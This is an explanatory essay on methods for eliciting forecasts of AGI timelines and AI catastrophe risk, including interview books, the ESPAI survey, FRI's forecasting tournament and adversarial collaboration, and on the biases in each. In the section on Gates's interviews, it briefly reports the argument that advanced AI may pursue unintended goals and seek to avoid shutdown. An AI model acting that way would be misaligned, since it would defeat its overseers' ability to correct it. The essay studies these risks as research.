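# Interviews with AI Builders and Structured Elicitation as Evidence about AI Risk

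## Four ways of asking about AI timelines and risk

Elicitation is the practice of getting a person to state a belief in a form that others can use, often a probability or a date. In the study of AI, people use it mainly to estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure either directly, so estimates rely on the opinions of informed people. Those opinions come from published interviews, expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations (joint studies by people who disagree).

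Estimates of AI timelines differ widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the answers of AI researchers and found even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. When they asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that estimates for advanced AI range from the next few years to centuries away, depending on the group and the definition. Estimates of risk differ even more. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2023) brought together two groups whose median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 0.10% and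 25%.

### Timelines and risk

A timeline is an estimate of when a milestone will arrive, given as a date or, more usefully, as the chance of arrival by each of several dates. Researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, in so many ways that most studies define their own milestone instead. Grace and colleagues used two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, used a narrower milestone. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), he asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and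 programming. An AI could reach Kruel's milestone before any machine could wire a new house, which HLMI requires.

Risk here means the probability that AI causes some specified disaster, and the specification matters as much as it does for dates. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A future in which billions of people live on comfortably but AI makes all the decisions wouldn't count under the first definition but might well count under the second.

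The two quantities are connected. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems,

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI by 2100).

People can agree on the first factor and disagree widely on the second. Rosenberg and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The skeptical group's median for powerful AI by 2100 was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, so hardly any of the 250-fold gap in risk comes from doubt that such AI will exist this century. The deadline also affects the answers, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2150 can be worried and still give a tiny probability for 2100. Some questions have no deadline. Grace and colleagues told respondents in one question to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, which sets the chance of arrival to 1 and makes the answers hard to compare with a forecast for 2100.

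Estimates of AI timelines and AI risk can't yet be checked against outcomes. A question about 2100 stays open until then, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. By mid-2025, though, 38 near-term questions from a 2022 tournament had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It is unknown whether skill on such questions carries over to questions about the end of the century, and Hadshar, writing with FRI about the same tournament, calls the evidence on long-range accuracy limited. For now, readers have to judge a long-range estimate largely by how it was produced.

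### The four methods

An interview compilation is a book, website or series that gathers conversations, with or without set questions. Many interviewees are AI builders, people who lead, fund or do research at an organisation developing advanced AI. The interviewer or editor chooses the guests and writes the questions, often adapting them to each guest and following up on answers. The result is a record of each person's reasoning, and it may include a number. Kruel's interviews were unusually uniform because he asked his respondents variants of one question, requesting the years to which they would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Usually nobody scores interviewees' predictions afterwards.

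Expert surveys are a form of structured elicitation, which uses set questions, a defined group of respondents and a fixed rule for combining the answers. Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They reused most questions from their earlier surveys and tested new ones in interviews with AI researchers and students. Each respondent got a partly random selection of questions and answered most of them by choosing a point on a scale, giving a probability or estimating a year. The organisers offered participants $50 or an equal donation to charity. The reward did not depend on their predictions, and nobody graded the forecasts.

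In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on set questions and earn rewards for accuracy. FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of a subject such as AI or nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. An open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked people to express interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. The organisers wrote the forecasting questions, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team spent about six months on definitions. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. They wrote down their reasons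 at each stage, and good explanations could win prizes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the event a persuasion-forecasting tournament.

It is hard to reward accuracy about the year 2100, because the prize money has to be paid long before the outcome is known. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Participants gave their own forecast and also guessed what the experts and superforecasters would say, and those who guessed best scored highest. This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, and those who do that well may or may not be good at predicting the future.

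Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, describe adversarial collaboration as a technique from ordinary science in which investigators with clashing models jointly design studies to test their competing predictions. No experiment can settle a question about 2100, so Rosenberg and colleagues had their participants look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of a larger question. They mostly sought cruxes that would resolve by 2030. To ensure disagreement, the organisers chose eleven skeptics from the XPT who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1%, and eleven concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. They began their search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023,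 the two sides argued on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions, suggesting ten minutes for each, and developed four in more detail. For those four, they recorded how likely each participant thought the crux event was and what the participant's probability of catastrophe would become if it happened. The team then rated each crux by how far its answer would shift beliefs on average. The method therefore mainly produces a list of questions worth watching. The 22 participants' average probability of catastrophe means very little, because the organisers selected them for their extreme views.

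Projects often mix these forms. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI asks a panel of experts set questions, as in a survey, but it returns to the same people over three years and includes superforecasters. In the Delphi method, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) covers alongside LEAP, a group of experts receives anonymous feedback over several rounds until they approach a consensus.

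### From a population to a published figure

Whatever the method, a stated estimate passes through a chain of choices on its way to the reader:

population → sample → stakes → wording → answer format → debate → aggregation → report

Each link can move the number, even if nobody involved learns anything new about AI.

The population is the group whose opinion the figure is supposed to represent. AI Impacts, the organisation behind ESPAI, notes that people who work on AGI probably have the most relevant expertise but are probably also too optimistic about dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. A poll at an AGI conference could therefore differ from a poll of machine-learning authors even if both asked the same questions. The sample is the part of the population that answers, which in the 2023 ESPAI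 was 15% of those with a working email address. If the rest hold different opinions, the result has non-response bias. Stakes are what a speaker gains or loses by giving one answer rather than another. A founder raising money has reasons to name an early date in public that an anonymous survey respondent does not have.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The gap between 2047 and 2116 may be one, since doing every task and doing every occupation sound like nearly the same achievement, although Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for it. They also varied the answer format, giving half their respondents fixed years and asking for probabilities, and giving the other half fixed probabilities and asking for years. Logically, both formats should elicit the same belief, but the fixed-years format produced later dates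 in all three ESPAI surveys. Where a method includes debate, people can revise their answers after hearing others. The revised number alone doesn't show whether they were responding to a good argument, deferring to others, or reacting to that month's news.

Aggregation combines many answers into one, and a report then presents the result to the public. Errors can enter even at the reporting stage. The Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out a mistake about a LEAP question that involved predicting other people's judgments.

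### Reading the numbers

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their count. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median is 5%, but the one very high answer raises the mean to 16%. Real surveys can show a similar gap. On one of the extinction questions that Grace and colleagues asked, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Both figures are correct, but the median describes the middle respondent, while the mean also depends on how high the most worried respondents' answers are. Percentiles generalise the median. A quarter of the answers lie below the 25th percentile, half below the 50th, which is the median, and three quarters below the 75th.

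A person who is unsure about a date holds a probability distribution over dates, which one can draw as a curve F(t) giving the chance that the event has happened by year t. The curve starts near 0 and climbs towards 1. Grace and colleagues collected three points on it from each respondent, for example 10% by one year, 50% by a later one and 90% by a later one still, and fitted a smooth curve of a standard type (a gamma distribution) through them. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

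F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, which may not be any respondent's own 50% date. If one person is 90% sure of arrival by 2040 and another is only 10% sure, the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040, though neither person would give that year as their own 50% date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the 2047 figure a median, which is correct for the averaged curve but easy to misread as the middle researcher's answer.

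Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten will occur. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, so nobody can establish it from a single forecast about 2100. A well-calibrated forecaster can also lack skill. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

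The Brier score measures accuracy question by question. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.01. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster's overall result is the average across questions. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is q but states p, they should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

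The same formula barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which is a weakness for questions about catastrophe. A forecaster who believes 1% and says 0.1% adds only (0.009)², or 0.000081, to the expected score, although the two figures differ tenfold. Even once the outcomes were known, it would take an enormous number of questions for Brier scores to separate a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

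### The methods compared

| Method | Who answers | Who words the questions | What organisers record | Reward or grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview compilation | People the interviewer or editor picks | The interviewer, often differently for each guest | A conversation, sometimes with a date or probability | Usually none |
| Expert survey | Members of a defined group who accept an invitation | The researchers, identically for everyone who gets a given version | Scale answers, probabilities and years | Sometimes a flat payment; no grading |
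| Forecasting tournament | Domain experts and superforecasters | The organisers, with detailed definitions | Probabilities and written reasons, often over several rounds | Rewards for accuracy, or for predicting other forecasters |
| Adversarial collaboration | People the organisers pick because they disagree | Participants propose cruxes; organisers turn them into questions | Probabilities before and after debate, and conditional on each crux | Organisers rate cruxes by how far the answers would shift beliefs |

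## Interview compilations and what they record

An interview turns into a forecast in stages. Someone chooses a guest and asks a question, an editor prints part of the answer, and other writers repeat the number in it. To judge that number, a reader needs to know who else the interviewer might have chosen, what the guest took the question to mean, and how sure the guest was. Much of this information tends to be missing by the time the reader sees the number.

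### From conversation to citation

Interviewers seldom choose guests to represent a field. In *AMA*, a recorded session of listeners' questions, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he considers whether he would enjoy spending one to two weeks reading everything a potential guest has written. He often turns down influential people who fail this test. This is a sensible way to choose podcast guests, but it gives no reason to expect their views to match those of AI researchers in general.

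In a long conversation, the interviewer improvises many of the questions. In that session Patel was talking to Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, friends who do research at the AI company Anthropic, and he credited them and a few others with giving him the ideas he draws on in interviews. Anthropic researchers therefore help shape the questions he asks people at AI companies. Interviewers who start from a script also change their questions. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI, starting with a standard list of questions, and revised the list as participants commented on it.

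The guest then has to decide what the question means. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often rejected this definition or said another question was more interesting, then answered the question they preferred. Defining a term in the script doesn't guarantee that guests will use that definition, but it makes it easier for the interviewer to notice when they answer a different question.

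Editing adds further selection. Patel said his book collects the "most insightful snippets" from his interviews, and insightful remarks may well be unusual ones. Many projects also let interviewees revise the text or withhold it. Sometimes the editor estimates an interviewee's answer. McLean published a chart of how many major breakthroughs experts thought human-level AI still needed. McLean had asked only some of them and inferred the other answers from the "vibe" of the conversation. McLean disclosed this, but copies of the chart might omit the disclosure.

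The effect of repeating a number is easiest to see when the original interviews are public. In March 2024 Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and published the results as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They asked each researcher how much faster AI progress would go if each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate. The published summary gave a range of 2 to 20 times faster, with a warning that the researchers were highly uncertain. Dividing the years of normal progress by the years each researcher thought the same progress would take in this scenario gives the following speedups.

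| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

The upper end of the range is one person's answer, and nobody else went above 10. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article for general readers, reported that research based on interviews with AI researchers put the possible speed-up at a factor of two to 20. It left out the number of interviewees and the 900-fold assumption. It then cited Davidson's own, much larger estimates without mentioning that Davidson had co-written the interview study. A reader could easily treat the study and Davidson's estimates as independent evidence, and assume the study represents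 the views of AI researchers in general.

### Ford's eighteen guesses

Martin Ford, a writer on technology and the future, interviewed 23 well-known AI scientists and entrepreneurs between February and August 2018 for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He admitted that any such list is subjective but was confident that others who knew the field would choose many of the same names. He interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the pioneers of deep learning (the neural-network method behind most recent AI), and people who doubted that deep learning was enough, such as Gary Marcus and Judea Pearl. Seven of the 23 worked or had worked for Google or its parent company.

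The conversations were mostly open-ended, but Ford asked everyone one question. In his introduction, the question is in what year human-level AI might be achieved "with a 50 percent probability". In the results at the back of the book, it is by what date there would be at least a 50% probability that AGI had been achieved. Neither wording includes a definition of the term it uses. Five people declined to answer, though Ford tried to persuade them. Only two of the 18 who answered let him print their names, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200).

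The 18 answers are 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188 and 2200. Ford reported the mean, 2099. The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth answer (2088) and the tenth (2098).

The five refusals could move the median by up to 25 years in either direction. If all five guests who refused had privately expected AGI later than anyone else on the list, or never, the median of the 23 would be 2118. If they had all expected it before 2029, the median would be 2068. The mean has no such limit, because a single guest who thought AGI would never arrive would leave it undefined.

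The years also look more exact than they are. Thirteen of the 18 guesses fall a multiple of ten years after 2018, perhaps because guests said "fifty years" or "a hundred years" and someone converted that to a date. Three more are round calendar years (2040, 2080 and 2200), which leaves only 2029 and 2036. The average doesn't describe a typical guest either, because four people expected AGI within about two decades and the other fourteen thought it was at least half a century away. Ford noted that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050, but only one of his guests gave a year in that range (2040), and the next date on the list is 2068.

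Anonymity may have made some guests more willing to guess, since nobody could later hold the date against them. But it also meant that readers can't tell which arguments, in some 500 pages of conversation about what AI can do and what it lacks, led to 2038 and which to 2168. The press had names for only two guesses, the earliest and the latest. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, reporting on the book when it came out, opened with Kurzweil's 2029 and Brooks's 2200 and placed much of the rest of the field somewhere in between. Ford told Axios that the field was unsettled, and his list supports that, but the article didn't mention the seven guests who answered between 2068 and 2098.

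### *The Scaling Era* and its reviewers

*The Scaling Era* (2025), by Patel and Gavin Leech, draws on Patel's podcast interviews with AI company leaders, researchers, and some economists and other scholars. The title refers to the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers give them more data and computing power. Patel and Leech arranged excerpts from the interviews by subject, so a chapter consists of around a dozen fragments from different people. The material ends in November 2024.

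The last and shortest chapter collects guests' answers about when AGI will arrive. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History* (2026) reports that the answers run from 2025 to 2040, and that some guests declined to give one. The reviewer welcomed the chapter as the book's only direct, like-for-like comparison. But Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* quotes a footnote to the chapter's title saying that "each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI", so the answers are much less directly comparable than they look. Suppose one guest means a program that can do any office job and says 2028, while another means robots that can also mend a roof and says 2038. The two may expect exactly the same events despite giving different dates. Guests could also both say 2030 while disagreeing about nearly everything that is going to happen.

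The reviewers also disagree about how much of the field the book covers. Arena credited Patel with giving readers the full spectrum of opinion. American Affairs disagreed and has the better case, since the book includes neither LeCun, who argues that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) are a dead end, nor Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will run into fundamental limits. Ford had interviewed both. The main dissenter in Patel's book is François Chollet, who created a well-known test of machine reasoning. The American Affairs reviewer called the book "a community talking to itself" but still thought it very valuable if readers know whose worldview they are getting. Since publication, Patel has interviewed Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, who expect less from scaling alone.

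American Affairs had high praise for Patel's access and preparation. Patel has never worked for an AI company, understands the technology, and avoids the controversies that journalists usually raise, so his guests are willing to think aloud. The reviewer also argued that the disagreements in the book are a reason not to dismiss it, since guests who were merely promoting their products would probably sound more alike. This argument has some merit, because people coordinating a sales pitch would hardly differ so openly about whether current safety methods are adequate. But the guests disagree less about dates. Every answer falls within 15 years, and only four of Ford's 18 guesses would fit in the same range. The guests' disagreements show that they think for themselves, but can't make up for the missing views of people Patel didn't interview.

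Arena admired the book as an honest portrait of uncertainty but sometimes found it frustrating because the editors rarely indicate who is right. In Goodreads reviews of *The Scaling Era*, Sebastian Gebski missed a sceptical voice and thought that guests with a stake in the technology had been careful not to say too much. Mindaugas Mozūras objected to the book's claim that language models complete 50 percent of code characters at Google, quoting a Google paper that adds that engineers accepted 37 percent of the suggestions. Leech replied that the paper's sentence is unclear but that its graph supports the book's reading. He also called the words "oral history" in the title an admission of fragility and modesty, which seems a fair description of a set of excerpts.

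### Interviewing people from a list

Few of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed would have been on Ford's or Patel's list of famous names. Gates held 97 conversations about the future of AI in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from those who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021. The other five came from outside recommendations. Gates wrote to strangers and paid them for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. About two thirds of the interviewees worked only in universities, and the largest group was PhD students.

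Gates asked whether AI systems able to replace all current human jobs would ever exist, and if so, when. At some point in the conversation, 75% said they would. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. These shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer. About a quarter of all 97 interviewees thought such AI would arrive within 50 years. Everyone who gave Patel a date put it at 2040 or earlier.

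Both interviewers held long one-on-one conversations, so the interview format can't explain a difference this large. The choice of guests probably explains a good part of it, but it can't explain all of it. Gates finished in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and many of Patel's interviews on AI came afterwards, when his guests had seen developments that Gates's had not. The definitions of AGI also differed, and requiring it to replace every human job is a demanding definition. Gates's data allow a weak check on the effect of guest selection with the date held constant. Among those who expected AGI at some point, people with longer timelines were somewhat more likely to work in universities, but the pattern was noisy and did not extend to those who said AGI would never arrive.

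A better test came three years later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that contributes to building better AI, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster until the process no longer needs people. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before and nine were academics. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. The academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Neither the release of ChatGPT nor a change of definition can explain the split, because all the interviews used the same script and definitions and took place within the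 same two months.

The interview script had no question asking for a date, so the study can't show how many years separate the two groups. The study is also small, and its recruits were not typical. The team invited 182 people, whom it found through papers on self-improving AI, related conference workshops and personal contacts. This probably left out academics who had never thought about the subject, so the gap between AI companies and universities as a whole could well be wider.

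*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) groups interviewees' explanations for the split into selection, proximity and hype. Selection means that people who believe in the technology go to work at the companies, proximity means that people inside have watched their own models exceed expectations, and hype means that companies want to impress investors. If proximity explains the split, company researchers know something that the academics don't and their opinion deserves extra weight, whereas selection and hype are reasons to discount it. The interviews can't settle which explanation is right, although people at the companies brought up selection themselves.

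### The interviewer's influence

Gates also recorded how the interviews affected the participants, which most compilations leave out. Of the 58 people with an answer on this, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 participants, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% had taken some new action in their work.

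The format of the interviews makes this less surprising. Before asking about AGI, Gates briefly described progress since 2012 and the money and talent that might keep it going. Gates later put two arguments to each researcher: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Many of the researchers had not met these ideas before, and only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Gates was therefore partly teaching, and many of the answers were first reactions.

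People can waver in their first reactions. Of the 95 people who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Of the 30 who said that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it. A survey would have recorded only one answer from each of these people, so the wavering would not have shown.

The 41% figure may overstate how common changes of mind were, because Gates tended not to ask about them when someone seemed very unlikely to have had one, especially if that person was growing frustrated. Gates also asked regularly only in the later interviews. If none of the other 39 participants changed their minds, the share falls to 25%. The same problem affects the finding that 13 of 55 researchers were potentially interested in working on alignment, since Gates was less likely to raise the matter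 with people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible. The project's own list of weaknesses includes its sorting of answers into categories. One person did most of the sorting, knowing whose answers they were, and nobody checked all of it.

Researchers who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect less often (45%) than those who had not, so the conversations did not simply persuade people. Those who accepted it may already have believed something similar, or the others may only have found the discussion interesting. The follow-up question did not ask which way anyone's views had changed.

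Field wrote that after 25 interviews the case for concern about self-improving AI was harder to dismiss than at the start. That may be a reasonable response to good evidence, but Field also sorted the interviewees' statements into themes without a second person to check the sorting, and used the AI model Claude to classify participants for the charts. These methods may have affected the counts. The paper's summary says 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the most capable research models for themselves, while the chart shows half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expecting companies to do so. Any difference not explained by the wording or the number of people counted may come from how each count treated people with mixed views.

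### What interviews add to a number

Interviews are more useful for finding out why people believe what they do than for collecting predicted dates, which a survey can do about as well. For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts asked AI risk researchers for their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but spent most of each conversation on what evidence they found convincing. Follow-up questions covered particular ways an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goal or seek power.

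Everyone AI Impacts interviewed was already concerned about AI risk and worked on reducing it, and the organisation warns that such people have an incentive to see the evidence as stronger than it is. This selection makes their probabilities a poor guide to other people's, but it matters less for their arguments, which a reader can examine without trusting the person who made them. Such a collection will lack the best case on the other side, though Gates's interviews supply some of it. Researchers in those interviews objected that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, and that humans also fail to do what others intend.

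Interviews can also describe a mechanism that an estimate alone leaves out. Most of the five researchers in Forethought's study thought that the time experiments take to run would slow even a fully automated company. One said that experiments were already queuing for computing power, so more researchers would mainly lengthen the queue. Another explained that running smaller experiments only partly solves this, because some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. An estimate that progress might go three times faster doesn't show what evidence should change it, but a reader who knows about the queue can watch the supply of chips and whether small experiments are getting better at predicting the results of large ones.

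Some of what interviewees know isn't available anywhere else. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it, whereas a PhD student said that raising such ideas in academic circles risked ridicule. Another participant said a company might stop selling its best model because $100,000 of computing power, if used for the company's own research, might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. These anonymous interviews recorded a concern inside the companies in 2025, before employees expressed it in a public statement. Field reports that by August 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement, which said their companies could be close to automating AI research.

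Interview compilations can also record doubts, if the editor leaves them in. Arena cites an exchange in which Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and thought the industry would get there by 2030. Kaplan then gave a 10% to 30% chance of being "just kind of nuts". A list of dates would include the 2030 estimate but leave out this doubt. Daniel Filan, one of the experts who spoke to McLean, pointed out that people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, because AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough at the time. He suspected that people were making the same mistake about language models. Filan thought human-level AI within ten years was possible, and said that giving numbers would add little to what he had already told McLean.

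Asking follow-up questions may be the most useful thing an interviewer can do. Field and colleagues often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain some discussion of milestones or such evidence. A professor in China gave the example of a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A researcher at an AI company pointed to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete on their own. The researcher estimated that this length was doubling about every four months and that perhaps five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a full working week. Five doublings at that rate would take 20 months, or until spring 2027 counting from the interview.

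## Who is asked and who answers

A survey's result depends on whom the organisers invite and which of those people answer. Optimists about AGI are more likely to work on building it, and people who think it dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe. A survey that invites only builders will therefore tend to find early dates, and one that invites only safety researchers will tend to find high risks, even if everybody replies. Even when the invitation list is fair, worried people may be more likely to answer than the rest. Gates picked most interviewees at random from conference papers, which guards against bias in who is invited but not in who accepts.

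### How ESPAI found its respondents

The 2023 round of ESPAI is useful for examining both selections because the organisers published figures for every stage. Grace and colleagues collected authors' names from six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
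| Addresses that worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The 15% response rate counts everyone who answered at least one question, and 95% of them reached the end. The results describe published AI authors, many of them students. They don't represent company researchers who published nothing that year, or economists and security specialists who study AI from outside the field. Within the field, the choice of venues seems to have mattered little. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 people who had published at those two conferences gave a date for HLMI within about three months of everyone else's.

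The organisers tried to attract people who had no particular interest in the subject. Their invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. They announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and offered $50 for an estimated 16 minutes' work. They had first tested the payment by offering it to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment gives bored or sceptical researchers a reason to reply that has nothing to do with AI risk.

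A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% could be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Respondents can still be unrepresentative when the response rate is ordinary, so the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women answered at around 66% of the base rate, authors with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84%. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

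None of these gaps could change the headline results much. Women were only about one in ten of those invited, and the typical extinction estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. The gap for Asia matters a little more, because respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and had a median extinction estimate of 10%, against 5% for Europeans and North Americans. Those who had studied in Asia made up about 39% of the respondents who answered the HLMI question and said where they had studied. If they had replied at the average rate, their share would have been about 46%, and the combined date would have been less than a year earlier. A sample without this gap would therefore have been slightly more worried.

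This check is limited because most of the traits the team could look up hardly predict opinions about AI. Imbalances in those traits are therefore unlikely to skew the results much, but a sample could match the population on gender, region and seniority and still contain twice the population's share of worried people.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Critics of ESPAI have made this charge. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, replies to it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

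Part of the reply is that even if some people left in annoyance when they reached the questions about extinction, too few left to matter much. Suppose 100 people start, the five least worried give up before the end, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skip the extinction question. That leaves about 90 answers, with nearly ten missing from the bottom of the list, so the median of the original 100 is at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. In ESPAI the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the recorded median, because 5% was a popular answer.

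This calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, and their absence could matter more. When Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, counting them would lower the share to 49% and the median to just below 5%. That assumption is very harsh, because these people could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third page mentions extinction.

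Most non-respondents, more than 15,000 people or 82% of those with working addresses, never opened the survey, so they could judge it only from the emails. A few may have recognised Grace's name or followed the links to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with the logos of different organisations, including one well known for its concern about AI risk, and each combination of logos drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before the later reminders. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

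Grace's best argument uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed the subject a few times, and are unlikely to have filled in the survey because they cared strongly about it. Their median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, a group that probably includes nearly all the professional safety researchers. Even if everyone in that group answered 5% or more on the long-run question, removing them would still leave about 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or above.

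It is less clear how much more worried the thoughtful respondents were. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%. On the long-run question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes among people who had thought more, but also that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance. The two figures can't both be right for the same group, because if 71% answered above 10%, the median must be above 10% too.

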